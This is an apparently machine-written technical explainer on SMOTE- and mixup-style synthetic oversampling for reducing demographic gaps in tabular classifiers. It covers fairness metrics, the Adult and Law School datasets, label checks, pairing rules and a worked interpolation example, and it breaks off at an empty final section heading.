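# Mixup-style synthetic oversampling to reduce group disparities in tabular classifiers

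## Group gaps in tabular prediction, and the idea of interpolating rows

Mixup-style synthetic oversampling methods change a classifier's training data so that the classifier treats demographic groups more alike. They create new training examples by averaging pairs of real ones, chosen so that rare combinations of group and outcome, such as women with high incomes, count for more in training. They are based on two older techniques, SMOTE (2002) and mixup (2017), neither of which concerned fairness. Researchers mostly test them on tables of records about people, such as census surveys, loan files and law students' exam results.

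A tabular classifier is a model that takes one row of a table and predicts a yes-or-no label. The row describes a person (age, education, weekly hours of work), and the label records an outcome, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000 or passed the bar exam. Logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks are common choices. Many of them first compute a score between 0 and 1 and return a yes, a "positive" prediction, when the score passes a threshold such as 0.5.

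A protected attribute is a characteristic such as sex or race, and people who share a value of it form a group. Rows with the same group and label form a cell. Two groups and two labels give four cells, for example women with high income, women with low income, men with high income, and men with low income. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive.

Deleting the protected column before training does not prevent group gaps, because other columns contain "redundant encodings" from which a model can recover the missing one (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). For example, Adult Income, the census table that most of this literature uses, has a relationship column whose values include "husband" and "wife". A model can also favour men without inferring anyone's sex. In the same table, roughly seven times as many men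 as women work more than 40 hours a week, although men outnumber women only two to one, so any model that uses hours to predict pay will tend to favour men. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on Adult without the sex column. Both models marked men as high earners about 19 percentage points more often than women.

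### Three ways to measure a gap

Three rates do most of the work. A group's positive rate is the share of its rows that the model marks positive. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the same share among rows whose true label is positive, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the same share among rows whose true label is negative. With y for the true label, ŷ for the prediction, and a and b for the two groups, the usual measures are:

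demographic parity gap = P(ŷ = 1 | a) − P(ŷ = 1 | b)

equal opportunity gap = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, b) = TPR(a) − TPR(b)

equalized odds gap = |TPR(a) − TPR(b)| + |FPR(a) − FPR(b)|

Demographic parity is the oldest of these criteria. Hardt and colleagues proposed the other two, equalized odds and equal opportunity, because they thought demographic parity had two flaws. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few examples of the second group. Second, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups, but it always satisfies equalized odds. Equal opportunity is a looser version of equalized odds that covers only people with a positive label. In lending,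 people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one in either group, but the criterion doesn't constrain decisions about people who would not repay.

Both of the newer criteria, however, treat the labels as correct. Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021) argue in *Bias in Machine Learning Software* that prejudiced human decisions produced some of the labels in common training sets. A model that matched such labels perfectly would have no equalized odds gap but would repeat every one of those decisions. Demographic parity ignores the labels, which is an advantage when they are unsound but a weakness otherwise.

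Published gaps are also hard to compare because papers compute them differently. The sum of absolute differences given above runs from 0 to 2. Chakraborty and colleagues instead average the two signed differences, so when a group has a lower TPR and a higher FPR, the differences can cancel and make the gap look small. Other papers compare average scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, but a small gap in scores does not guarantee a small gap after thresholding.

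### Adult Income and Law School

Adult Income has 48,842 rows, one per person, with fourteen descriptive columns and a label for income above $50,000. Its documentation gave the source only as a "1994 Census database". *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) matched the columns one at a time against government records and traced the rows to the Annual Social and Economic Supplement of the 1994 Current Population Survey. The table has 32,650 men and 16,192 women. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) reports base rates of 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women, and of 25.4% for white and 15.3% for non-white people. Many researchers drop the 3,620 rows with missing values, which leaves 45,222 and raises the base rates slightly.

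The $50,000 threshold in Adult is an odd choice. According to Ding and colleagues, it was the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, but the 89th among women and the 88th among Black people. The scarcity of high-income women in the dataset is therefore partly a result of the threshold. An ordinary logistic regression is also more accurate on women (92.7%) than overall (85%), because "low income" is correct for about nine in ten women. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold, the fairness gaps changed in size, and so did the accuracy that models lost when the researchers closed those gaps. More than 300 fairness papers had used Adult by the time these findings were published.

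The Law School data come from a survey that the Law School Admission Council ran across 163 American law schools in 1991. The version that Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) describe in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* has 20,798 students and twelve columns, including the label, which records whether the student passed the bar exam on the first try. Race, reduced to white and non-white, is a common protected attribute. The pass rate was 92.1% for white students and 72.3% for non-white students. Other versions have slightly different numbers of students and columns. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) uses the name "Law School" for a quite different dataset, which has over 100,000 applications from 2005 to 2007 and is used to predict admission.

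The cell sizes below follow from the figures in Le Quy and colleagues, with Adult in its cleaned version.

| Table | Group | Positive label | Negative label | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Women | about 1,700 | about 13,000 | 11.4% |
| Adult Income | Men | about 9,500 | about 21,000 | 31.3% |
| Law School | Non-white students | about 2,400 | about 900 | 72.3% |
| Law School | White students | 16,114 | 1,377 | 92.1% |

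The base rates of the two groups differ by about 20 points in both Adult and Law School, but the tables have different rarest cells. In Adult, the rarest cell is women who succeeded. Law School has few failures overall, and fewest among non-white students. Oversampling only the rarest cell would therefore add good outcomes for the disadvantaged group in Adult and bad ones in Law School.

### Equal error rates still leave a gap

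Every positive prediction falls either on a row whose true label is positive or on one whose true label is negative. The first kind of row makes up a share of the group equal to its base rate, and the model marks a fraction TPR of them. The second kind makes up the rest, and the model marks a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

positive rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

Now take two groups for which the model has exactly the same TPR and the same FPR, so that the equalized odds gap is zero. Subtract one group's equation from the other's:

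demographic parity gap = (TPR − FPR) × (base rate of a − base rate of b)

Suppose a classifier trained on Adult correctly identifies 70% of the high earners of each sex and wrongly labels 10% of the low earners of each sex as high earners. It selects 0.70 × 0.304 + 0.10 × 0.696 = 28.2% of men and 0.70 × 0.109 + 0.10 × 0.891 = 16.5% of women. The gap is 11.7 points, even though both error rates are the same for men and women. The women's selection rate is 59% of the men's, which would fail the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.

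By the same equation, closing that gap by selecting 28.2% of women, while still finding 70% of the high earners among them, would raise the classifier's false positive rate for women from 10% to about 23%. If base rates differ and a classifier's predictions carry any information (TPR above FPR), its demographic parity gap and equalized odds gap cannot both be zero.

Le Quy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the Adult dataset that correctly identified 31.9% of high-earning women and 30.1% of high-earning men. Its false positive rates were 4.8% for women and 5.7% for men. Although these rates are nearly equal across the two groups, the demographic parity gap was 5.6 points in favour of men.

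When error rates do differ, Rivas and Frank show that the gap splits exactly into three parts:

demographic parity gap = base rate(a) × [TPR(a) − TPR(b)] + (1 − base rate(a)) × [FPR(a) − FPR(b)] + [base rate(a) − base rate(b)] × [TPR(b) − FPR(b)]

With men as group a, the three parts for Le Quy and colleagues' model are about −0.6, +0.7 and +5.4 points, so nearly all of its gap comes from base rates. In Rivas and Frank's own logistic regression, the TPR was 12 points higher for men, which accounts for about 4 points of the 19-point gap. The model's overall accuracy suggests that base rates account for roughly 10 more, and higher false positive rates for men would account for the rest.

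The two logistic regressions on the same table have such different demographic parity gaps, 5.6 and 19 points, partly because Le Quy and colleagues' model was weak. It missed about 70% of the high earners, so TPR − FPR was small, which also made the base-rate part of the gap small. A perfect classifier would have a gap of 19.5 points on Adult, the full difference in base rates. A model that predicts "pass" for every student in Law School has TPR and FPR both equal to 1, no gap on any of the three measures, and 89% accuracy. A small demographic parity gap can therefore mean that a model has learned very little, and it's worth checking for this before crediting any method with reducing the gap.

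Reducing one gap between groups can also reverse another. Rivas and Frank took models they had trained on deliberately perturbed inputs and added a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. In the neural network, the demographic parity gap fell from 18.3 to 10.0 points, while the equal opportunity gap went from 8.7 points in favour of men to 8.7 in favour of women. In the logistic regression, the equal opportunity gap went from 17.3 points in favour of men to 3.0 in favour of women, but that last figure is hard to distinguish from zero because there were only three runs, with a spread of more than 4 points between them.

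### SMOTE and mixup

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, was a response to scarce labels. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, had data from mammograms in which 260 of 11,183 samples were calcifications. A model that always answers "no" is 97.68% accurate on such data and of no use to anyone. People had tried copying the rare rows, but a decision tree responds to copies by drawing small, tight boxes around them, which is overfitting. Chawla and colleagues made new rows instead. Take a row x₁ of the scarce class, find its five nearest neighbours within that class, pick one of them at random as x₂, and draw a mixing weight λ at random between 0 and 1:

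new row = x₁ + λ × (x₂ − x₁)

The new row gets the scarce label. In the paper's worked example, x₁ is (6, 4) and x₂ is (4, 3), so λ = 0.5 gives (5, 3.5), halfway between them. The paper's prose and later accounts place new rows on the line between x₁ and x₂, but the paper's pseudocode draws a new λ for every column, which scatters the rows through the box with x₁ and x₂ at opposite corners. Because the new rows fill in the space between real ones, the tree learns a broader region for the scarce class.

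Chawla and colleagues found modest gains when they combined SMOTE with discarding some majority rows, compared with discarding alone. On the mammography data, the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.926 to 0.933 at best. They also tested on Adult, but only as a case of unequal labels, with 11,687 high earners out of 48,842 people. SMOTE still became popular, and in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) count more than 34,000 works that cite it.

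Mixup came from deep learning and had a different target. Large neural networks can memorise their training data, even when the labels are random, and their predictions can swing wildly on inputs just outside it. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trained networks on blends of two randomly drawn examples, and blended the labels as well:

new row = (1 − λ) × x₁ + λ × x₂

new label = (1 − λ) × y₁ + λ × y₂

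The first line is the SMOTE formula rearranged. The second is new and interpolates the labels, so a negative example blended with a positive one at λ = 0.3 gets the label 0.3. Zhang and colleagues attach λ to the first example rather than the second, but this makes no difference because they draw λ from a symmetric distribution, Beta(α, α). At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. As α shrinks towards 0, nearly every blend is almost identical to one of the two original examples, so the method approaches ordinary training.

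Mixup greatly reduced memorisation of wrong labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half the labels in a set of small images with noise, an ordinary network finished training with a test error of 44.6%, and a mixup network with 12.7%. They also found that blending only examples with the same label did not bring the gains they had seen with mixup. SMOTE blends only rows from the same class. It also adds its rows once, before training, to change how common a class is, whereas mixup makes new blends in every batch without changing the average class balance.

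Neither technique takes account of groups. If SMOTE oversamples the high-income class in Adult, about 85% of the new rows will start from a man's row, because men make up about 85% of that class. The fairness versions change which groups' rows are mixed. *Data Augmentation via Subgroup Mixup for Improving Fairness* (Navarro, Little and colleagues, 2023) creates each new row by starting from a row in one chosen cell and moving towards a row in another, while *Fair Mixup* (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021) uses mixed rows only to compute a penalty on the model. Adding rows can change the base rates in the training table but not among the people the model is later applied to, so any narrowing of the demographic parity gap among those people has to come through the model's true and false positive rates.

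## Finding the cause of a gap and choosing which rows to mix

The same gap between two groups can have different causes. A table may contain few women, many women but few with high incomes, or unfair labels. The cause determines which rows are worth mixing, and for some causes mixing doesn't help. Most of the diagnosis requires only counts and averages, so it can be done before training.

### Counts and averages

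The first step is to count the rows in each combination of group and label. For the full Adult table, *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla, 2022) reports 1,769 women with high income and 14,423 with low income, compared with 9,918 men with high income and 22,732 with low income. Women are the smaller group and have a lower rate of high income.

In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) distinguish group-size imbalance, where one group has fewer rows than another, from prevalence imbalance, where the groups have different base rates. They prove that under certain conditions either one can cause an equal opportunity gap. You can tell them apart by dividing the number of positive and negative rows in each group by the group's size. For example, if a table has 10 positive and 10 negative rows from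 one group and 100 of each from another, the smaller group has only a tenth as many positive rows, but both base rates are 50%, so the groups differ only in size. The Adult and Law School datasets have both kinds of imbalance.

Averaging the other columns within each cell shows whether the groups differ in them, which counts can't show. Dividing the differences between cells by each column's standard deviation makes columns in different units, such as hours and years of age, comparable. Comparing high-earning women with high-earning men shows how far the groups differ when the outcome is the same, and comparing them with low-earning women shows which columns are associated with the outcome within one group.

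Navarro and colleagues use a simple model of these differences in their simulations:

average of a cell = shift due to the label + shift due to the group

Each shift is a list of numbers, one per column, so it has a direction as well as a size. The group shift and the label shift can point in similar directions, as when men and high earners both tend to work longer hours. A model that distinguishes the labels well will then give one group higher scores, even among people with the same outcome. The share of the group shift that lies along the label shift is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 87% at 30 degrees and zero at 90 degrees.

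The formula also implies that the step from low to high income is the same for women as for men. The averages may not fit this. For example, education might separate high from low earners among men, while hours worked do so among women. One model for everybody may then fit neither group well. *FairSelect* (2026), an evaluation that builds datasets with known causes of bias, includes this case and pairs it with models that treat subgroups separately. Mixing across groups suits this case poorly, since a row halfway between a man and a woman would follow neither group's pattern.

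Navarro and colleagues recommend measuring shifts between cells before choosing which to mix. They don't name a statistic or a cut-off, so the user has to judge how large a shift must be to matter.

### Checking the labels

Counts and averages don't show whether the labels record unfair decisions. Lawyers use situation testing to find such decisions. A man and a woman with nearly equal qualifications apply for the same job, and observers compare how the employer treats them. Chakraborty and colleagues adapted the idea for Fair-SMOTE, their oversampling method. They train a logistic regression on data that includes the protected attribute and predict every row. Then they flip the attribute in every row, from male to female or from white to non-white, and predict again. A row fails the test if its prediction changes.

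On Adult, 11% of rows failed the check for sex and 3% failed it for race. In the cleaned Adult table, 11% is about 5,000 rows, nearly three times the number of high-earning women. Across the ten datasets tested, failure rates ranged from 3% to 19%, with the highest for age in a bank-marketing dataset. Fair-SMOTE deletes the failing rows after balancing the cells, so the check covers both real and synthetic rows.

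Chakraborty and colleagues treat the failures as biased labels, but the test compares two predictions and never consults the row's recorded label. A little algebra shows what it does pick out. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of a positive label are a sum of contributions from the columns. Write s for the sum from everything except sex, and β for the extra amount that men receive. The model marks a woman positive when s ≥ 0 and a man when s + β ≥ 0, so flipping sex changes the prediction exactly when

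−β ≤ s < 0

These are the rows near the threshold. If β were 0.8, a man with a predicted probability of 60% would drop to 40% if the sex column were changed to female, and fail the test. A man at 90% would drop only to 80% and pass. A woman with an excellent record whom a prejudiced official turned down also passes if her s is well above 0, even though her label is wrong. The failure rate therefore depends on how much weight the model gives the sex column and how many people are near the threshold. In Adult, the label is an income from a survey, and a failing row doesn't indicate that anyone recorded the income wrongly.

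The test also misses discrimination through other columns, because flipping sex leaves "husband" unchanged. Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, trained decision trees on Adult with a version of SMOTE that ignores groups. Flipping sex changed the predictions by only about 1 point on their measure, yet the demographic parity gap was 31 points. The low failure rate for race in Fair-SMOTE's test may likewise mean only that other columns carry information about race.

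Later checks address some of these weaknesses. Chakraborty, Majumder and Tu (2022), in *Fair-SSL*, train one logistic regression on men and another on women, and accept a row's label only if both models predict it. This check uses the recorded label, but it also rejects correct labels when either model makes a mistake. With models that are 85% accurate on Adult, at least 15% of rows would fail. Few women in the data earn more than $50,000, so a model trained only on women is likely to miss many of those who do, and the check could reject much of this scarcest cell. Rejected rows stay in the data without their labels, and a semi-supervised model, which learns from labelled and unlabelled rows together, supplies new ones. The researchers had first tried to crowdsource new labels, but ordinary volunteers lacked the expertise to label financial, medical and court records.

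*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) compares the rejection rate among the k people most like a given person with the rate among the k people most like a counterfactual version of that person. The counterfactual version changes the protected attribute and whatever else a causal model says would change with it. The experiments use k from 15 to 250, and 30 is common in legal practice. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), sketches a proof that this comparison and a simple flip can disagree in either direction. For instance, a model might reject both a woman and her male counterpart, so that the flip finds no difference, yet reject all 30 of the women most like her and only 20 of the 30 men most like him. The drawback is that someone has to specify the causal model, and the results depend on it.

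The label check matters here because interpolation copies labelling errors. A new row between two women labelled "high income" gets the same label, whether or not those labels are right. The copying is heaviest in the smallest cell. Raising Adult's 1,769 high-earning women to the 22,732 rows of the largest cell takes 20,963 new rows, so each real row, including any mislabelled one, is the starting point for about 12 new ones. Where the labels are decisions, a woman whom the decision-maker unfairly rejected stays in the negative cell however many positive rows are added, and the new positive rows resemble only the women whom the original decisions favoured.

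New rows can also have the wrong label even when both parents were labelled correctly. Intharah and colleagues cite a critical review and a follow-up on medical data, which found that SMOTE's synthetic minority points often lie closer to held-out real majority rows than to minority rows. Only 6 of 71 studies used a direct check that could detect this.

### Both parents from one cell

Within-cell interpolation, which mixes only rows with the same group and label, is the most cautious pairing. Fair-SMOTE picks a random row, finds its two nearest neighbours in the same cell, and uses them to make a new row close to the first. It repeats this until every cell is as large as the largest. A new row's label and group are never ambiguous, because its parent rows share both. The user also doesn't need to know which group is disadvantaged, since the procedure treats all four cells alike.

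Interpolating within a cell adds little information beyond what its real rows contain. If a cell has ten rows, hundreds of new ones will cluster around those ten, and a flexible model can overfit them much as it overfits copies. Within-cell interpolation also leaves the distance between groups unchanged. If high-earning women and high-earning men typically differ in hours and occupation, they will still differ after oversampling.

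Lammers and colleagues applied the method to data streams, where rows arrive one at a time and the model updates continuously. They keep a window of recent rows, split it into the four cells, add rows to whichever cells are short, and apply the flip test to each row before training on it. On KDD Census, which has 299,285 people, 6% of them with the positive label, they compared this with the version of SMOTE that balances only the labels. The equal opportunity gap fell from 9.0 to 1.3 points, and the difference in false positive rates fell from 7.1 to 3.3. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, rose from 78.8% to 80.1%. These are large improvements, but the comparison changes both the balancing and the label check, so we can't tell how much the pairing contributed.

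### Neighbours from the whole scarce class

Dablain and colleagues' method, Fair Oversampling, adds rows only to the scarcer label, with enough in each group to make the two labels equally common. In the full Adult table, it adds 12,654 rows for women and 12,814 for men. Both groups then have a base rate of 50%, though men still outnumber women.

The method picks neighbours for the group that needs fewer rows from that group's own cell, and neighbours for the other group from the whole scarce class. On Adult, it therefore mixes high-earning women only with each other, but may mix a high-earning man with a high-earning woman if she is among his nearest neighbours. Dablain and colleagues report that this reduced bias, and attribute the reduction to blurring the difference between the two groups.

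Dablain and colleagues offer little evidence for the blurring itself. None of their four experiments compares the two ways of choosing neighbours, and their pseudocode contradicts their text by drawing the second group's neighbours from its own cell too. Even if the code follows the text, most of Adult's high earners are men, so a high-earning man's nearest neighbours are probably mostly men anyway. The choice of which group crosses over also depends on a difference of only 160 rows (12,814 versus 12,654), which another sample of the same population could easily reverse. Fair Oversampling does not check labels, because Dablain and colleagues assume the recorded labels are correct.

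### A source cell and a target cell

In Navarro and colleagues' subgroup mixup, the user chooses which boundary to cross by naming a source cell, usually the one that is scarcest relative to its group, and a target cell. For each randomly chosen source row, the method finds the nearest rows in the target cell and places a new row between the source row and each of them. Each new row takes the label and group of the nearer parent.

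Cross-group mixing combines rows that have the same label but come from different groups. For example, every new row between a high-earning woman and a high-earning man is labelled "high income", so a model fitted to these rows learns to keep its prediction constant between the two people and relies less on the columns that distinguish them. Navarro and colleagues suggest cross-group mixing when the groups' averages are far apart. One risk is that low earners occupy the space between the high earners being mixed, in which case the new rows put positive labels where negative ones belong and raise the false positive rate.

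Cross-class mixing combines two rows from the same group that have different labels. Between a high-earning woman and a low-earning one, the label switches at the midpoint, which gives the model examples on both sides of a boundary for women. This should help when a group is so small that the other group's rows would otherwise determine where the boundary falls. The method assumes that the boundary belongs at the midpoint. Borderline-SMOTE2, from 2005, makes a weaker assumption. *Oversampling for Imbalanced Learning Based on K-Means and SMOTE* (2017) explains that Borderline-SMOTE2 also mixes a scarce-class row with a neighbour from the other class, but keeps the mixing weight λ below 0.5 so that the new row stays closer to the scarce parent.

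Combined mixing interpolates rows from one scarce cell with rows that have the same label in the other group, and with rows that have the other label in the same group. Mixing across groups encourages the model to treat the groups alike, and mixing across labels gives it a clearer boundary inside the scarce group.

When Navarro and colleagues mix rows from two different cells, they draw λ from a symmetric distribution, so on average half of the new rows are nearer to the target and take its label or group. Generating 1,000 rows from high-earning women towards low-earning women therefore adds about 500 rows to each cell.

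### Three simulations

Navarro and colleagues tried one pairing on each of three kinds of imbalance. They generated rows with ten numeric columns whose averages follow the formula given earlier, and repeated each simulation on five datasets.

| Imbalance | Group 0: positive, negative | Group 1: positive, negative | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 10, 10 | 100, 100 | Cross-class, within group 0 |
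| Scarce positive label | 60, 100 | 10, 100 | Cross-group, among positives |
| One scarce cell | 10, 200 | 200, 200 | Combined, from group 0's positives |

They trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a small neural network. They also tested the original data and four other methods: ordinary mixup between random rows of different classes, adding copies of real rows with the group swapped, adversarial debiasing, and the Fair Mixup penalty. In adversarial debiasing, the classifier trains against a second model that is trained to predict each person's group from the classifier's predictions. Each method used the same number of training rows. Methods that add data doubled the table, and the rest trained on rows resampled to the same size. The results are plotted as accuracy against demographic parity, which shows the direction of each change more clearly than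 its size.

In the small-group simulation, both groups have a base rate of 50%. All 220 new rows belong to group 0, which grows from 20 rows to 240 and becomes slightly larger than group 1. With the random forest, subgroup mixup narrowed the parity gap and kept or improved accuracy, while ordinary mixup did no better on parity than training on the original data. With the neural network, subgroup mixup and the Fair Mixup penalty both narrowed the gap with little loss of accuracy, and subgroup mixup narrowed it more.

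When positive labels are scarce, the two groups' base rates start at 37.5% and 9.1%. All 270 new rows are positive and divide about evenly between the groups, which raises the base rates in the training data to roughly 66% and 59%. The random forest gained more in both accuracy and parity from subgroup mixup than from any other method. The neural network was about equally fair with subgroup mixup, the penalty or neither, but most accurate with subgroup mixup.

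In the last and hardest simulation, only 10 of group 0's 210 rows are positive, compared with half of group 1's, and the label and group shifts are 30 degrees apart. Combined mixing did better than the original data, ordinary mixup and adversarial debiasing. For the neural network, it narrowed the gap without losing accuracy. The Fair Mixup penalty, an older method, narrowed the gap further but lost accuracy, so it is the better choice here for a user who cares mainly about parity.

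Copying rows with the group swapped produced high parity throughout, but accuracy fell to around 50%, which is what tossing a coin would achieve.

These results support subgroup mixup more strongly than they support the rule for choosing a pairing. Navarro and colleagues tested each pairing only on the imbalance they had matched it with, so cross-group mixing might have done just as well in the small-group simulation. For each simulation, they also chose the distribution of λ that gave the highest sum of accuracy and fairness, the same two measures they report. The simulated groups differ by a constant shift, which suits straight-line mixing better than a real table with categories such as occupation would. For Law School, their one real table, they chose the pairing from the small-group simulation, cross-class mixing among non-white students, although base rates also differ between groups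 in that table.

### Pairing rules from 2025 and 2026

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) includes a useful control for cross-group mixing. One method mixed rows with the same label across racial and sex groups, and the control mixed rows with the same label from different states and survey years. If the benefit came from interpolation in general, the two methods should do about equally well. The test used logistic regression on four prediction tasks from US census surveys, with 28 train-test splits per task and five random seeds, for 560 combinations. Both methods added about one new row per real row.

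The figures below are average changes in percentage points relative to ordinary training. Tomar's equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate between the highest and lowest groups.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing across protected groups | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Mixing across states and years | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
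| Reweighting | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

Mixing across groups seems to matter for the gap by race, since mixing across states and years barely changed it. But the effect is small, and reweighting had the same effect without reducing accuracy. The averages probably understate the effect of cross-group mixing, because they include runs in which Tomar hid some or all of the group labels. When all the labels are hidden, the method is identical to ordinary training.

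The effect also varied between tasks, which the averages don't show. When Tomar measured the gap across combinations of race and sex, cross-group mixing reduced it by 2.0 points for predicting income, compared with 0.8 for reweighting, but increased it by 2.5 points for predicting whether people had moved home. Tomar applied the same rule to every task without first checking cell counts or averages. The results fit the view that the pairing should depend on the table, but they don't show that a diagnosis would have identified the income task in advance.

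*FairContrast* (2025) pairs rows more selectively. It trains a neural network to place paired rows close together in its internal representation, and makes no new rows. Most rows pair within their own cell, so low-earning women pair with low-earning women. But high-earning men, the favoured group's positive cell, pair with high-earning women. Fair Oversampling also mixes high-earning men with high-earning women on Adult, but only because men happen to need slightly more rows. *FairContrast* does it deliberately, to make positive predictions depend less on the protected attribute, in line with equal opportunity.

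Ma and colleagues replace part of the diagnosis with a search. They try adding different numbers of synthetic rows to each of the four cells, measure the results on real rows kept out of training, and choose the combination with the smallest equal opportunity gap that stays within a limit on lost accuracy. The search determines which cells should grow but not which parents to use, so it could be combined with any of the generators described here that stay within a cell.

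### From diagnosis to pairing

The table below gives a first pairing to try for each finding. The label check comes first because synthetic rows get their labels from the original rows under every pairing. Three of the recommendations each rest on a single simulation, so it is worth comparing the chosen pairing with within-cell interpolation on held-out real data.

| Finding | First choice | Basis |
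|---|---|---|
| Labels record decisions that look unfair | No mixing until suspect rows have new labels or are gone | Interpolation copies the labels of its parents |
| Columns predict the outcome differently in each group | No cross-group mixing; consider separate models | A case that *FairSelect* simulates |
| Cells are unequal but none is tiny, and groups have similar averages | Within-cell interpolation | Chakraborty and colleagues; Lammers and colleagues |
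| One label is scarce in both groups, and groups have similar averages | Within-cell interpolation, or neighbours from the whole scarce class | Dablain and colleagues, who did not test the choice of neighbours separately |
| One group is small, but base rates are similar | Cross-class mixing inside the small group | Small-group simulation by Navarro and colleagues |
| Positives are scarce, more so in one group, and groups' averages are far apart | Cross-group mixing among positives | Scarce-label simulation by Navarro and colleagues |
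| One cell is nearly empty, and the group shift resembles the label shift | Combined mixing from that cell, or the Fair Mixup penalty if parity matters more than accuracy | Scarce-cell simulation by Navarro and colleagues |

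## Making a synthetic row from two real ones

Once the user has chosen a source cell and a target cell, making a new row takes a few lines of code. The steps below follow Navarro and colleagues' definition of subgroup mixup, with data preparation added at the start.

1. Split off the test rows and leave them unchanged.
2. Scale the columns, using only the training rows to set the scale.
3. Pick a random row x₁ from the source cell and find its K nearest neighbours in the target cell.
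4. Draw the mixing weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution.
5. For a neighbour x₂, compute new row = (1 − λ) × x₁ + λ × x₂.
6. Give the new row a label and a group.

Within-cell interpolation follows the same steps, with one cell as both source and target.

Choosing K and α requires held-out rows that are separate from the test rows. In 35 of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues audited, the researchers picked settings using results on the evaluation data, which makes a method look better than it is.

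Scaling matters because "nearest" depends on the units. In Adult, capital gains run up to $99,999 and education runs from 1 to 16, so without scaling, a $1,000 difference in capital gains outweighs any difference in education. Chakraborty and colleagues scale every column from 0 to 1. The $1,000 difference then counts as 0.01, and eight steps of education count as 0.53. Scaling affects only the choice of neighbours, since a row 30% of the way between two others is 30% of the way in any units.

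Categorical features are usually one-hot encoded, with one 0-or-1 column for each category. Two people with different occupations differ by 1 in two columns, a distance of about 1.41, while the youngest and oldest people in the table differ by only 1 in scaled age. The search will match people mostly on their categories unless the user gives those columns less weight.

In step 4, Navarro and colleagues draw one λ for each source row and use it for all K neighbours, so 1,000 new rows come from only 200 draws when K = 5. Drawing a fresh source row and a fresh λ for every new row is just as easy and gives more varied rows.

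The subtraction in step 5 is easy to reverse. Chakraborty and colleagues and Dablain and colleagues both print the SMOTE formula as x₁ + λ × (x₁ − x₂), which moves away from the neighbour. With λ = 0.5, Chawla and colleagues' pair, (6, 4) and (4, 3), would then give (7, 4.5) instead of (5, 3.5). Code based on either paper needs the two terms in the subtraction swapped.

### Small and large α

The value of α decides whether new rows stay near their parents or gather in the middle. These shares follow from the Beta distribution:

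| α | λ within 0.1 of either end | λ between 0.25 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 97% |

At α = 0.2, most new rows nearly copy one parent, while at α = 8 nearly all blend the two. In tests on a large set of photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy and that large values made the networks underfit. When they deliberately corrupted the labels, values of 8 and 32 worked best. None of these tests measured fairness, so they offer little guidance for tabular data about people beyond a range of values to try.

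### A worked example

In this example, the source row is a high-earning woman, the target row is a low-earning woman, and λ is 0.3. Both rows are invented but use the columns of the Adult dataset.

| Column | Source row | Target row | New row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 | 30 | 37 |
| Education (1 to 16) | 14 | 10 | 12.8 |
| Weekly hours | 45 | 35 | 42 |
| Occupation: manager | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Occupation: sales | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
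| Sex | woman | woman | woman |
| High income | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The age, for instance, is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 = 37. The user first has to choose how to set the label, shown in the last row of the table. Original mixup keeps it at 0.7, while subgroup mixup rounds it to 1 because the new row is nearer to the high earner. If the target had been a high-earning man, the label would be 1 with both methods, and subgroup mixup would round the group to "woman".

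### Fractional or rounded labels

A neural network can train directly on a label of 0.7. With the usual log loss, this is equivalent to including the row twice, once as a positive with weight 0.7 and once as a negative with weight 0.3. Standard decision-tree software takes whole labels, so rounding is convenient, but trees can still use fractional labels if the user includes each row twice, weighted in the same way.

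Rounding each blend's label to that of its nearer parent seems to lose much of mixup's benefit on images. With the training settings that suited mixup best, Zhang and colleagues' network misclassified 5.53% of small test images after ordinary training, 4.24% after mixup with fractional labels, and 5.17% after mixup with rounded labels. With stronger regularisation, rounding was worse than ordinary training (5.72% against 5.18%).

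The evidence for tables is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tried fractional labels on six small tables, and the error fell on five and stayed the same on the sixth. The largest drop was from 56.6% to 46.3%, on a table of heart-rhythm records. But these networks were probably undertrained, because the ordinary network misclassified 21.3% of the Iris flower data, which simple models classify almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues did not try rounded labels on the tables.

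Rounding the labels also works poorly when α is large. Two cross-class blends of the same pair at λ = 0.49 and λ = 0.51 are almost identical but get opposite labels. At α = 8, about 57% of new rows have λ within 0.1 of 0.5, so many of them are effectively label noise. A small or moderate α is safer with rounded labels.

### Where 1,000 new rows end up

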